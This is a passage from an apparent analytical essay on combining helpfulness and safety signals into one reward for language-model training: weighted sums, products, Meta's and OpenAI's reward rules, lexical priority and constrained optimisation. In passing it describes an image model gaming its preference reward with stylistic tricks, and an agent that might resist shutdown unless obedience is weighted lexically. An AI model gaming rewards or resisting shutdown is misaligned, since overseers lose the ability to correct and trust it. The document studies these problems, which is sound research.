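| Full compliance | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial answer | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The last column is a simple case of Tchebycheff scalarization, which scores a response by the signal that falls furthest short of its ideal value. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among the rules researchers have tried on language models, along with sums with fixed weights, weights that change during training, and Lagrangian methods, which adjust a weight until a constraint holds.

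A KL penalty spreads probability across the answers, but a weighted sum still can't reproduce the product's preference for the partial answer. If the reference model finds all three answers equally likely and β is 0.1, a model trained on the equal-weights sum gives the partial answer 16% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the product. No positive weights, at any penalty strength, can raise the partial answer's probability above its initial one third.

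The usual explanation is geometric. A response or policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* applies this definition to whole policies. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal options, and all three answers are on it. If we plot them with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, the partial answer lies just inside the straight line from compliance to refusal. The front is therefore concave there, meaning that it dents inward.

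Choosing by weighted sum is like setting a ruler at a slope fixed by the weights, sliding it outward across the plot, and taking the last option it touches. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this with hyperplanes, which replace the ruler when there are more than two objectives. An option in a dent is never the last one touched, so no weights can choose it. If the partial answer scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would stick out beyond the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would choose it. Response B stuck out in the same way in the earlier question about cleaning products, which is why equal weights chose it.

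Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted combinations cannot reach the compromises that lie in such dents. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same objection about language models and adds that a sum lets extra helpfulness offset violations of safety, law or privacy, even though these should be non-negotiable.

How much the dent matters depends on what the model can write. If a model only produces full compliance and bare refusals, even a cleverer merging rule can't yield anything in between. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each of a set of safety prompts. More than 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more didn't raise the ceiling. They conclude that the prompt limits the available trade-offs, so they rewrite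 prompts to mix safety with an ordinary request.

### The coin-flip reply

A defender of weighted sums can answer that dents disappear if policies can be random. A model that complies half the time and refuses half the time averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which beats the partial answer on both. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between always complying and always refusing. The averages that random policies can reach form a region without dents, and every point on its outer edge maximizes the weighted sum for some set of weights. This applies to language models because they are random policies.

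The mathematics is right, with a minor problem. An expected reward never has a mixture as its only maximum, so here the even mixture only ties with constant compliance and constant refusal. The bigger problem is averaging, because under the coin-flip policy half of the people who ask get the dangerous material in full, and refusing the other half doesn't undo that.

So the order of averaging and merging matters. With the product rule, the coin-flip policy's average scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and their product, 0.25, beats the partial answer's 0.16. But each answer the policy gives has a product of 0, so its average product is 0. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the result of averaging first the scalarized expected return and the result of merging first the expected scalarized return. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, which makes the distinction easy to overlook.

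If every answer has to be acceptable, the second quantity is the right one. Language-model training normally estimates this quantity, because the program merges each response's scores before averaging over responses. The first quantity suits signals where a good case can make up for a bad one. For example, a company that pays for computing time can reasonably care about the average length of an answer.

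The order also affects how well training works. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried non-linear rules inside proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. It kept a separate loss for each objective and merged the losses with rules such as a smooth maximum. These rules can in theory reach concave regions, but they conflicted with PPO's clipping and made performance worse. A product that the grader computes for each response should avoid this conflict, because PPO then receives an ordinary reward.

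### Llama 2: a switch

Published recipes include rules much less tidy than a weighted sum. The chat version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released openly in 2023, learned from two reward models, one for safety (R_s) and one for helpfulness (R_h). For a prompt p and a generated response g, *Llama 2* (2023) defines the combined reward as

R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p) if is_safety(p) or R_s(g | p) < 0.15,
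R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p) otherwise.

Here is_safety(p) means that Meta tagged the prompt as one that might elicit an unsafe response. The program then rescales the result, which doesn't change the order.

Under this rule, the partial answer scores highest on an untagged prompt, with 0.4. Compliance falls below the threshold and scores 0, and the refusal gets its helpfulness score of 0. On a tagged prompt, the refusal scores highest, with 1.

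Fixed weights can't reproduce Meta's rule even in a simpler case without a dent. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Meta's rule ranks the first higher on an untagged prompt and the second higher on a tagged one. A fixed weighted sum gives each pair of scores the same total on both prompts, so it must rank them the same way both times.

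That answers the question for the rule, but not how differently a model trained with a fixed sum would have turned out. On a prompt about baking bread, nearly every response is safe, so a fixed sum would rank them by helpfulness, just as the switch does. On a tagged prompt, a large weight on safety would come close to ranking by safety alone. But the same weight would also magnify small, meaningless differences in the safety scores of bread recipes. Only a training run with a fixed sum on the same data could show how much this would harm the model.

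The switch also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. If that rate carries over to untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe responses there would be rewarded on helpfulness alone.

### Rule-based rewards: a sum with products inside

OpenAI's rule-based rewards look at first like a success for fixed weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give the total reward for a prompt p and a completion c as

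R_tot(p,c) = R_rm(p,c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p,c).

R_rm is a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Most features φᵢ are a grader's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. Before reinforcement learning starts, a small program fits the weights on artificial responses whose correct ranking follows from the rules. It penalizes weights that don't score a better response at least one point above a worse one.

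In human evaluations, 97.3% of the largest model's responses were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures.

But the features already contain much of the context. OpenAI's policy sorts prompts into those that call for a hard refusal, a gentler refusal or compliance. Full compliance is unacceptable for the first kind and desirable for the last, so no single weight on the "fully complies" feature could suit both. Mu and colleagues use 20, 23 and 18 features for the three kinds, which suggests separate weights for each. The formula also includes five summary features, such as the probability that a response is "ideal", which the program calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements, so the formula is not a plain weighted sum of those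 probabilities.

An experiment in the appendix comes close to testing a single set of constants. Mu and colleagues gave the five summary features hand-picked weights of 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1 instead of fitted ones, and used the same weights for all three kinds of prompt. With these weights multiplied by ten, a medium-sized model avoided disallowed content in 98.6% of cases and avoided wrongly refusing in 87.7%. With the fitted weights, the figures were 94.5% and 93.7%. (The appendix table appears to swap these two columns, so the figures here follow the text.) The balance shifted toward caution, but the combined score fell only from 94.1 to 92.9. So one set of constants can do nearly as well as tailored ones if someone has already built the difference between prompts into the signals.

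### Safe-completions: a product

A year later OpenAI put the product on the outside. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training that went into GPT-5. For prompts that raise a safety question, one grader gives response i a helpfulness score hᵢ and another gives it a safety score sᵢ, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ.

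A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. Under this rule, the safety score is in effect the weight on helpfulness. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward of a perfectly safe response, but only 0.02 to that of a response with a safety score of 0.2.

The three-answer example shows that no weighted sum of h and s can match this. But a defender of fixed weights could reply that log h + log s, with weights of 1 and 1, ranks responses exactly as h · s does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Even taking square roots would let a weighted sum pick the partial answer, since its two scores of 0.4 would each become 0.63. Whether the front has a dent therefore depends partly on the scale the graders use.

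The test therefore requires specifying the signals first. If a defender may recompute them at will, h · s can itself become a signal with a weight of 1, and the fixed-weights claim can never fail. If the signals are the scores as the graders give them, the claim fails for safe-completions. Rescaling the scores can't make fixed weights reproduce Meta's switch, because the same pair of scores has to rank differently on different prompts. Context is thus a more serious problem for fixed weights than concavity, although the critics have written more about concavity.

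Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. In a blind comparison, human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, with the rest tied. In automatic grading, the largest safety gains were on prompts with unclear intent (9 percentage points) and malicious intent (10 points).

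GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so a second comparison, between two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, is more informative. Reviewers rated 90% of answers from the safe-completions model as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained model. The helpfulness win rates were 53% and 30%, respectively.

Both comparisons set the new method against refusal training, so neither tests a product against a weighted sum. The new method also changed more than the formula. It first trained the model to imitate examples of partial answers, and its helpfulness grader gives credit for useful alternatives offered with a refusal. Suppose such a refusal scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. An equal-weights sum gives it 0.8 and gives dangerous compliance only 0.5, so a fixed sum would also favour the refusal. Much of the gain could have come from better grading and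 examples.

### A gate and a veto

The most direct comparison so far comes from image generation. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, start with three rewards. One predicts which images people will prefer, one measures whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, and one penalizes unrequested additions. The program normalizes each and calls the results z. The total is

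R = w_pref z̄_pref + w_faith z_faith + w_constr g z_constr.

All three weights are 1 throughout. The gate g is 1 if a classifier predicts that the user wants strict adherence to the prompt, and 0 otherwise. Someone who asks for a minimalist image probably doesn't want extra objects, but someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may welcome a woman or some flowers.

The bar over z_pref marks a veto. During training the model had learned to please the preference reward with tricks, such as drifting into photorealism when the user wanted a storybook illustration. If a detector finds such a trick, v = 1, and otherwise v = 0. Then

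z̄_pref = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0).

The veto removes a trick image's preference reward if it is positive and leaves it unchanged if it is negative. Subtracting a constant penalty c from every trick image can't reproduce this. With a preference weight of 1 and all other rewards equal, the veto ranks a trick image with a preference score of 1.5 below a clean image with 0.1, which the penalty matches only if c is more than 1.4. The veto also ranks a trick image with −0.5 above a clean one with −0.6, which requires c to be less than 0.1.

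Ban and colleagues trained both versions on the image model FLUX.2-dev, each with two different preference rewards. A language model judged how often the results beat the original model:

| Comparison | With their own preference reward | With PickScore, a public one |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for additions on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same penalty, gated | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Trick detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
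| Trick detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The gate and the veto both win, and a second judge agreed on the direction every time. But this is evidence against only one set of constants, because Ban and colleagues tried only a weight of 1 for the added detector reward. They also ran a single random seed. A smaller weight might have done less damage. The second and fourth rows show that adding the veto didn't beat the gated version with no detectors. The damage came from adding the detectors as a reward. The paper's explanation is that a model can get an added reward just by learning to satisfy the detectors, while a veto gives no reward for good behaviour.

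Fixed weights can almost reproduce the ranking that some gates give and still train a model differently. Liu and colleagues give a general form for gates that stop a model from pursuing an easy reward at the expense of a harder one with higher priority: the easy reward rₖ counts only if the harder reward rₗ reaches a threshold t, and is 0 otherwise. Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1, and brevity counts only when the answer is correct. A short correct answer then gets 2, a long correct one gets 1, and any wrong answer gets 0. With fixed weights of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, correct answers get 1.1 if short and 1 if long, and wrong answers get 0.1 if short and 0 if long. The order is the same except that short wrong answers now beat long wrong ones. That exception can matter a lot when every answer in a group is wrong, because only brevity then varies, and GRPO's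 division by the standard deviation cancels its weight, however small.

### A reward that reads the prompt

In a shorter version of their article from 2023, Vamplew and colleagues write that a scalar reward encodes "a single, fixed weighting of objectives". For language models this is wrong, and the scalar side has a good reply to everything that depends on context. A reward function takes the prompt as an input, so the weights can depend on the prompt as well:

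R(x,y) = w₁(x)r₁(x,y) + … + wₙ(x)rₙ(x,y).

This is still one scalar function of prompt and response. Meta's switch has this form if the weights may also depend on the response's safety score, and a product needs no weights at all. Context-dependent weights defeat the fixed-weights claim and leave the single-function claim standing. Nor is this the empty trick of defining a reward from behaviour one already has. Meta and OpenAI wrote down their rules and built their graders before training the models on them. (Ban and colleagues' reward is a slightly worse fit, because they normalize over each batch.)

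Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that a "weighted combination of objectives", in its plain sense, is enough to express what developers want. A tag, category or gate now determines which objective should prevail, and the reward is only as good as whatever sets it. Human and automatic labels for the kind of response a prompt deserves agreed 85% of the time on Mu and colleagues' compliance prompts and 90% on their hard-refusal prompts. In a check by Ban and colleagues, people agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. If a reward function misclassifies a prompt, training will optimize for the wrong balance as efficiently as it would for the right one. The single-function claim, in the restricted form worth arguing about, requires scores that stay correct on prompts nobody anticipated, and these agreement rates leave that in doubt.

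The critics' case is weaker than they tend to admit. Weighted sums can't reach concave regions, but the product and the Tchebycheff rule can, and each still produces a single number. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* starts from the limits of linear scalarization but draws conclusions about "scalar objectives" in general. These recipes have the separate rewards and the utility function that Vamplew and colleagues ask for, but they apply the function in the grader, before the model learns from the result. The critics can still dispute whether the model itself should see the separate scores, and whether there are preferences, such as a strict ranking of principles, that no function of this kind can express.

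## Test whether a ranking of principles survives as a number

Vamplew and colleagues give strict priority orderings, also called lexical orderings, as an example of preferences that no scalar can represent. Someone who ranks safety above helpfulness in this way picks the safer of two responses, even if it is only slightly safer and far less helpful, and considers helpfulness only when the two are equally safe.

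### The order with no number

The economist Gérard Debreu used this kind of order in 1954 to show that some preferences have no real-valued representation. Let safety s and helpfulness h each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose some function u gives a higher number to every lexically better response. At each safety level, u(s,1) must be higher than u(s,0), which leaves a gap between the two. Gaps at different safety levels cannot overlap, because the least helpful response at the higher level still beats the most helpful one at the lower level. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions fit in a numbered list, and no such list can hold all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore more safety levels than fractions, so u cannot exist.

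This rules out every function, including products, thresholds and anything a neural network might compute. But the proof needs both qualities to vary continuously. A chat model's responses are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can be put in a numbered list, and any complete, non-circular ranking of the items on such a list can be represented by numerical scores. If the developer caps response length, the list is finite and each response's position in the ranking can serve as its score. So for any one prompt, some reward function ranks every possible response in lexical order, however finely safety is scored.

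Policies are different, because probabilities vary continuously. In the earlier example about cleaning products, a model can average 0.9 for safety by always giving Response B, which scores 0.7 for helpfulness. It can also average 0.9 for safety by giving the full recipe one time in seven and declining otherwise, but its helpfulness then averages 0.21. Across a whole range of safety levels, policies that are equally safe can differ in helpfulness like this, so Debreu's argument applies. If someone ranks policies by average safety and breaks ties by average helpfulness, no score of any form can reproduce the complete ranking.

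### The axiom that breaks

Bowling and colleagues show which assumption a lexical order violates. They take a goal to be a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets the five conditions introduced earlier, which they call completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. In that case there is a utility u whose expected value is higher for whatever the ranking prefers, and it builds up step by step:

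u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t is the first step of a history, h is the rest, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t).

The continuity axiom requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Let A be a safe answer with a helpfulness of 1, B a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5, and C a dangerous answer. A person who ranks safety lexically first prefers B to any gamble between A and C that has even the slightest chance of C. If that chance is zero, the gamble is just A, which this person prefers to B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

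A lexical order over average scores satisfies the other three classical axioms. It ranks any two policies, its preferences never form a cycle, and its preference between two options doesn't change when both are mixed with the same third option. If safety and helpfulness both add up over the steps of a history, it also satisfies the fifth axiom, with γ = 1. Then continuity is the only axiom it violates. Bowling and colleagues point out that Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and extended the theory to multidimensional utilities, which is roughly what the critics of scalar reward want. Whether the conflict counts against scalar reward or against strict rankings depends on whether it is reasonable to refuse every gamble of this kind, and the theorem doesn't answer that question.

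### A safety weight of eleven

A defender of weighted sums can reply by making one weight very large. Suppose a grader scores safety in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness anywhere from 0 to 1, and the reward is

w × safety + helpfulness.

One step of safety adds 0.1w to the total, and two responses can differ in helpfulness by at most 1. With any w above 10, the safer response always gets the higher total, and helpfulness decides between equally safe ones. This fixed weighted sum therefore reproduces the lexical order over single responses exactly. A finer safety scale needs a larger weight. Steps of 0.01 require w above 100, and the required weight grows without limit as the steps shrink toward a continuous scale.

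The same weight fails for policies. Compare two models, one forthcoming and one cautious:

| Policy | Average safety | Average helpfulness | 11 × safety + helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forthcoming: completely unsafe 5% of the time, otherwise safe | 0.95 | 0.9 | 11.35 |
| Cautious: always safe | 1 | 0.3 | 11.30 |

The cautious policy is lexically better, but the forthcoming policy has the higher expected reward. The cautious policy gains 11 × 0.05 = 0.55 by avoiding a 5% chance of total safety failure, but it loses 0.6 in helpfulness. A weight above 12 would fix this case. If the forthcoming policy failed only 1% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 60, and for one failure in 10,000 it would have to exceed 6,000, so no finite weight works for every failure rate.

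The critics are right about this, but the single-function claim still holds because it concerns only the policy with the highest expected reward. The lexically best policy always gives the safest response to a prompt, and the most helpful of these if several are equally safe. At a weight of 11, that policy also earns the highest expected reward. The two rankings disagree about policies that fall short of the maximum, such as the two in the table. A model that gave the same answers as the forthcoming model, but refused in the 5% of cases where the forthcoming model fails, would have an average safety of 1 and a helpfulness of at least 0.85, and would beat both under either ranking.

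But trained models don't follow their principles perfectly. The same parameters handle every prompt, so a change that makes a model more forthcoming about medicines may also make it give harmful answers about poisons more often. If every policy that training can reach has some failing like this, training has to weigh harmful answers against helpful ones, and any finite weight sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for a harmful answer.

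The KL penalty causes a smaller shortfall. Suppose a useless response is one step safer than a perfectly helpful one. At a weight of 11, the useless response gets 1.1 for its extra safety and the helpful one gets 1 for its helpfulness, a difference of 0.1. If the reference model finds the two equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model will still give the less safe one 27% of the time. At a weight of 20, this falls below 0.01%. So a weight just large enough to get the order right can leave behaviour that is far from lexical, and a moderately larger weight mostly corrects this.

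### What OpenAI's specification ranks

How much this matters depends on whether AI developers want a lexical order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a ranking that resembles one, called the chain of command. The version of 27 October 2025 gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer (a customer who builds products on OpenAI's models), user and guideline.

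The levels differ in how easily others can override them, as OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post published in March. The post also describes parts of the document that don't rank anything:

| Part of the specification | Example | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, at root or system level | No help with making a bomb | Users and developers can't override them |
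| User-level defaults | Being truthful and objective | Explicit instructions can override them |
| Guidelines | Not swearing | Context is enough, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate |
| Decision rubrics | Limiting an agent's side effects | The model balances several considerations against getting the task done |

OpenAI says the rubrics are meant to make choices consistent "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The company's broadest aims, such as being as helpful as possible and minimizing harm, have no strict order either. OpenAI considers them too general to settle hard cases and gives more specific instructions for those.

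Only the hard rules resemble a lexical priority, and they work differently from one. The document tells the model to collect every instruction that might apply, discard any that conflict with a higher one, and follow the rest. The model doesn't have to maximize safety before it tries to be helpful. As long as a bread recipe breaks no rule, the model can concentrate on making it good. A lexical order over finely graded safety would make the model prefer a dull recipe that scored 1.00 for safety to an excellent one that scored 0.99.

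Rules that a response either obeys or breaks are easy to turn into numbers. Suppose a grader gives 16 points if a response obeys the applicable root rules, 8 for system instructions, 4 for developer, 2 for user and 1 for guidelines. Each level is worth more than all the levels below it combined, so this fixed weighted sum ranks single responses in exact lexical order. The total also shows which levels a response obeyed. A total of 21 can only mean that it obeyed the root, developer and guideline instructions and broke the other two.

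Deciding which instructions apply is the hard part. A user's tone can cancel a guideline, a later message can replace an earlier one at the same level, and an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with even the implied intent of a higher one. The five constants can stay the same for every prompt, but the grader has to work out each time what they multiply. The ranking also can't resolve a conflict between two root principles, so the document adds a separate rule that the model should default to inaction.

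OpenAI revises the document often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August that covered, among other things, how models should handle false premises. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from the third-party tracker Releasebot, records another revision on 29 October. That revision reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and clarifies how models should use judgement in unfamiliar situations. If models are meant to weigh these values against each other, the newer text is even less like a lexical order.

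### From written rules to a score

A written ranking affects a model only if training teaches the model to follow it. OpenAI says no single method teaches everything in the specification. It says deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, helps but isn't a complete solution. In the two OpenAI recipes described earlier, rule-based rewards and safe-completions, a grader compares each response with written rules and returns numbers, and a formula combines those numbers.

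A formula that combines scores into one number may not preserve the ranking of principles. Safe-completions multiplies safety by helpfulness, so a response with 0.9 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets 0.9, while one with 1 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness gets 0.8. A lexical order that ranks safety first would prefer the second response. Under multiplication, greater helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score unless that score is zero.

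Rule-based rewards stay closer to a ranking, but Mu and colleagues aim for a one-point margin between better and worse responses, which adds distances that a ranking doesn't contain. Written rules may rank a polite refusal above a judgemental one without specifying by how much. Because training averages scores over many responses, the distance between the two determines how many judgemental refusals one more good answer elsewhere can offset. Someone has to choose these distances or use a program to fit them, and the specification offers little guidance.

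Large weights also magnify a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader gives harmless answers 1.0 for safety if they include a disclaimer and 0.9 if they don't. With equal weights, a disclaimer would add only as much to the total as a tenth of the helpfulness scale. With a weight of 11 on safety, it would add 1.1, more than the whole helpfulness scale, so the model would be trained to put disclaimers on bread recipes even if this made the recipes useless. Random scoring errors would partly cancel over a long training run, but a consistent bias like this one would not.

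### Training on the ranking itself

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) tried to teach a model a strict order without choosing weights. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, needs no human labels. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness, using written definitions of both. It then reads all the answers and scores and writes a refined answer. The method drops the prompt unless the refined answer beats all the others on both scores, and also drops prompts whose scores vary too much to be reliable.

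The program then pairs the remaining answers. The preferred answer in each pair is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if they are equally harmless. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of SimPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on material from 300 prompts in a safety dataset called SafeRLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored its answers to 500 test prompts. They compared the result with versions trained on pairs ranked by a fixed weighted sum:

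| Version of the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted sum, 6 to 4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 8 to 2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9 to 1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Priority Alignment | 9.90 | 7.14 |

Strict priority and the weighted sum rank answers almost identically, although the last two rows seem to show that strict priority gives a more helpful model that is no less safe. The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two answers can differ in helpfulness by at most 9 points. With weights of 9 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, one point of harmlessness counts as much as that maximum difference. The weighted sum therefore orders every pair of answers as strict priority does, except that two answers tie if one is one point more harmless and nine points less helpful.

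So the extra helpfulness almost certainly has another source, most likely the refined answers and the filtering, which the weighted versions apparently lacked. Chance may also play a part, since harmlessness fell when its share of the weight rose from 6 to 8, which is hard to explain as an effect of the weights.

The method gives harmlessness less priority than its name suggests. Pairs that include the refined answer involve no conflict, because that answer won on both scores and any positive weights would rank it first. The training loss also gives more weight to pairs whose total scores are further apart, counting the two qualities equally. If the preferred answer is three points more harmless but three points less helpful, the totals are equal and the pair has no effect on training, even though the priority of harmlessness makes a difference in pairs like this.

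Huang and colleagues don't evaluate their models lexically either. A strict order that puts harmlessness first would favour a version trained with another loss, which scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness. They favour the full method, which scored 9.90 and 7.14, because it has the best trade-off. For comparisons with other methods, they use weighted averages in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. The other version would overtake the full method only if harmlessness counted more than about 22 times as much. Their preference is sensible, since hardly anyone would give up 1.34 points of helpfulness to gain 0.06 points of harmlessness, as a strict order requires.

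On some unfamiliar prompts, the model behaved more as a strict order would allow. On WildGuard, a safety dataset it had not trained on, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. But on JailbreakTrigger, another dataset it had not trained on, both scores rose.

An appendix to the paper also proves that λ × harmlessness + helpfulness reproduces the lexical order once λ is large enough, which supports the defenders of weighted sums. For scores from 1 to 10, the paper's formula gives a λ of 20, though any value above 9 works. Huang and colleagues say this guarantees that training "will never trade away safety for marginal gains in usefulness". The proof is sound for comparisons of single answers, but it doesn't cover whole policies. At any finite λ, a small enough reduction in a policy's failure rate adds less to the weighted sum than a gain in helpfulness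 does.

### When the tasks keep coming

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that for some instructions no finite weight is large enough. Their example is an AI agent that should shut down when told to, neither prevent nor provoke a shutdown otherwise, and do its work well in the meantime. One could set the agent's reward to the value of its task plus a bonus γ for obeying the shutdown instruction. If γ exceeds any possible difference in task value, the agent does best by obeying.

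A fixed bonus can fail when the agent has several tasks, because their values add up. If each task is worth up to 1, a bonus of 5 is enough to outweigh any four tasks but not always six. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which can be arbitrarily large. An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

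Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. The first entry records whether the agent obeyed the shutdown instruction, and the second gives the value of its tasks. This utility is non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of completed tasks adds up to one act of obedience, whereas in ordinary arithmetic enough copies of a small positive amount will exceed any large one. They suggest a similar structure for language models, with system-level instructions taking strict priority over those of users.

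A defender of scalar reward can reasonably answer that training runs have a limited number of tasks and conversations have a limited length, so the competing reward is also limited and a developer can always choose a bonus that exceeds it. The objection works better as a warning about reusing weights. A weight that secures a rule in short chats may fail without notice once the same model works as an agent through hundreds of tasks, because the competing reward has grown while the weight has stayed the same.

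Benavoli and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to strict orders. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an agent that ranked "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They reply that the shutdown instruction avoids most of this difficulty because its meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, much as a qualified pilot stands ready when an autopilot switches off. They consider vaguer principles substantially harder but not impossible, and they leave to future work how to build such a utility into a system.

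The objection applies to much more than driving. Under a lexical order, helpfulness counts only when two options are exactly tied on safety. If a grader scores safety on a continuous scale, or if one compares policies by how often they fail, exact ties are rare. A brilliant model would then rank below a useless one whose failure rate was lower by one in a billion. Ties are common when grades are coarse or rules are pass-or-fail, but in those cases a large enough weight on safety puts single responses in the same order as the lexical ranking. The strict rankings that no number can represent are therefore mostly ones that nobody should want. A developer who wants safety to come first without letting tiny differences decide everything needs a threshold above which further safety no longer takes priority. Huang and colleagues define priority alignment this way, although their rule for ranking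 pairs has no threshold.

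## Test whether constraints and refusals can be priced

A constraint is a threshold of this kind. The developer asks for the most helpful model whose harmfulness stays within a limit, and safety beyond the limit earns nothing extra. Give each response a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm, and choose a limit d. The constrained problem is then to

maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over prompts and the model's responses. When a task has many steps and both quantities add up along the way, researchers call it a constrained Markov decision process.

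The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximizes L also maximizes the expected value of r − λc. That is a fixed weighted sum with weights of 1 and −λ. If the right price always led to the constrained optimum, fixed weights could replace a limit.

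### One request and a limit of 10%

Suppose a borderline request has only two possible responses. Complying has a reward and a cost of 1, and refusing has a reward and a cost of 0. The developer accepts compliance at most 10% of the time. (This would be an odd limit for a single request, but a limit on average harm over thousands of requests has the same form.) If the model complies with probability p, its expected reward and cost are both p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.1.

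No value of λ makes the 10% policy the only optimum. The expected value of r − λc is (1 − λ)p. If λ is below 1, this is highest when the model always complies, and if λ is above 1, it is highest when the model always refuses. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0, so training on this reward doesn't favor the 10% policy over constant compliance.

Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that the difficulty is general. An ordinary problem with one reward always has a non-random optimal policy, but some constrained problems can only be solved by a random one. In his example, an agent starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one, staying left earns nothing, and being on the right earns +1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 60%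 of the time, it does best by moving right in two thirds of those cases. When the constrained reward is added to the main one using the optimal multiplier, this policy only ties with infinitely many others, some of which break the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

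He concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with such constraints. But a result in his notes makes this objection much weaker for chat models. With n constraints, there is an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states. In single-turn chat each prompt is a state, so one limit on average harm requires random behaviour on at most one prompt. Suppose a model faces 10,000 equally common requests, each with a different ratio of helpfulness to harm. With the right penalty λ per unit of harm, the model complies when the ratio is above λ and refuses when it is below. This determines its response to all but one request, and a mistake on that one hardly changes the average.

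### When mixing reverses a preference

Bowling and colleagues take up Szepesvári's objection and trace it to their axioms. Their example has an agent that acts twice, choosing L or R each time, so there are four possible histories. Its goal is to maximize the expected value of one reward, r₁, while the expected value of another, r₂, stays at or above 0. These invented payoffs fit their description:

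| History | r₁ | r₂ |
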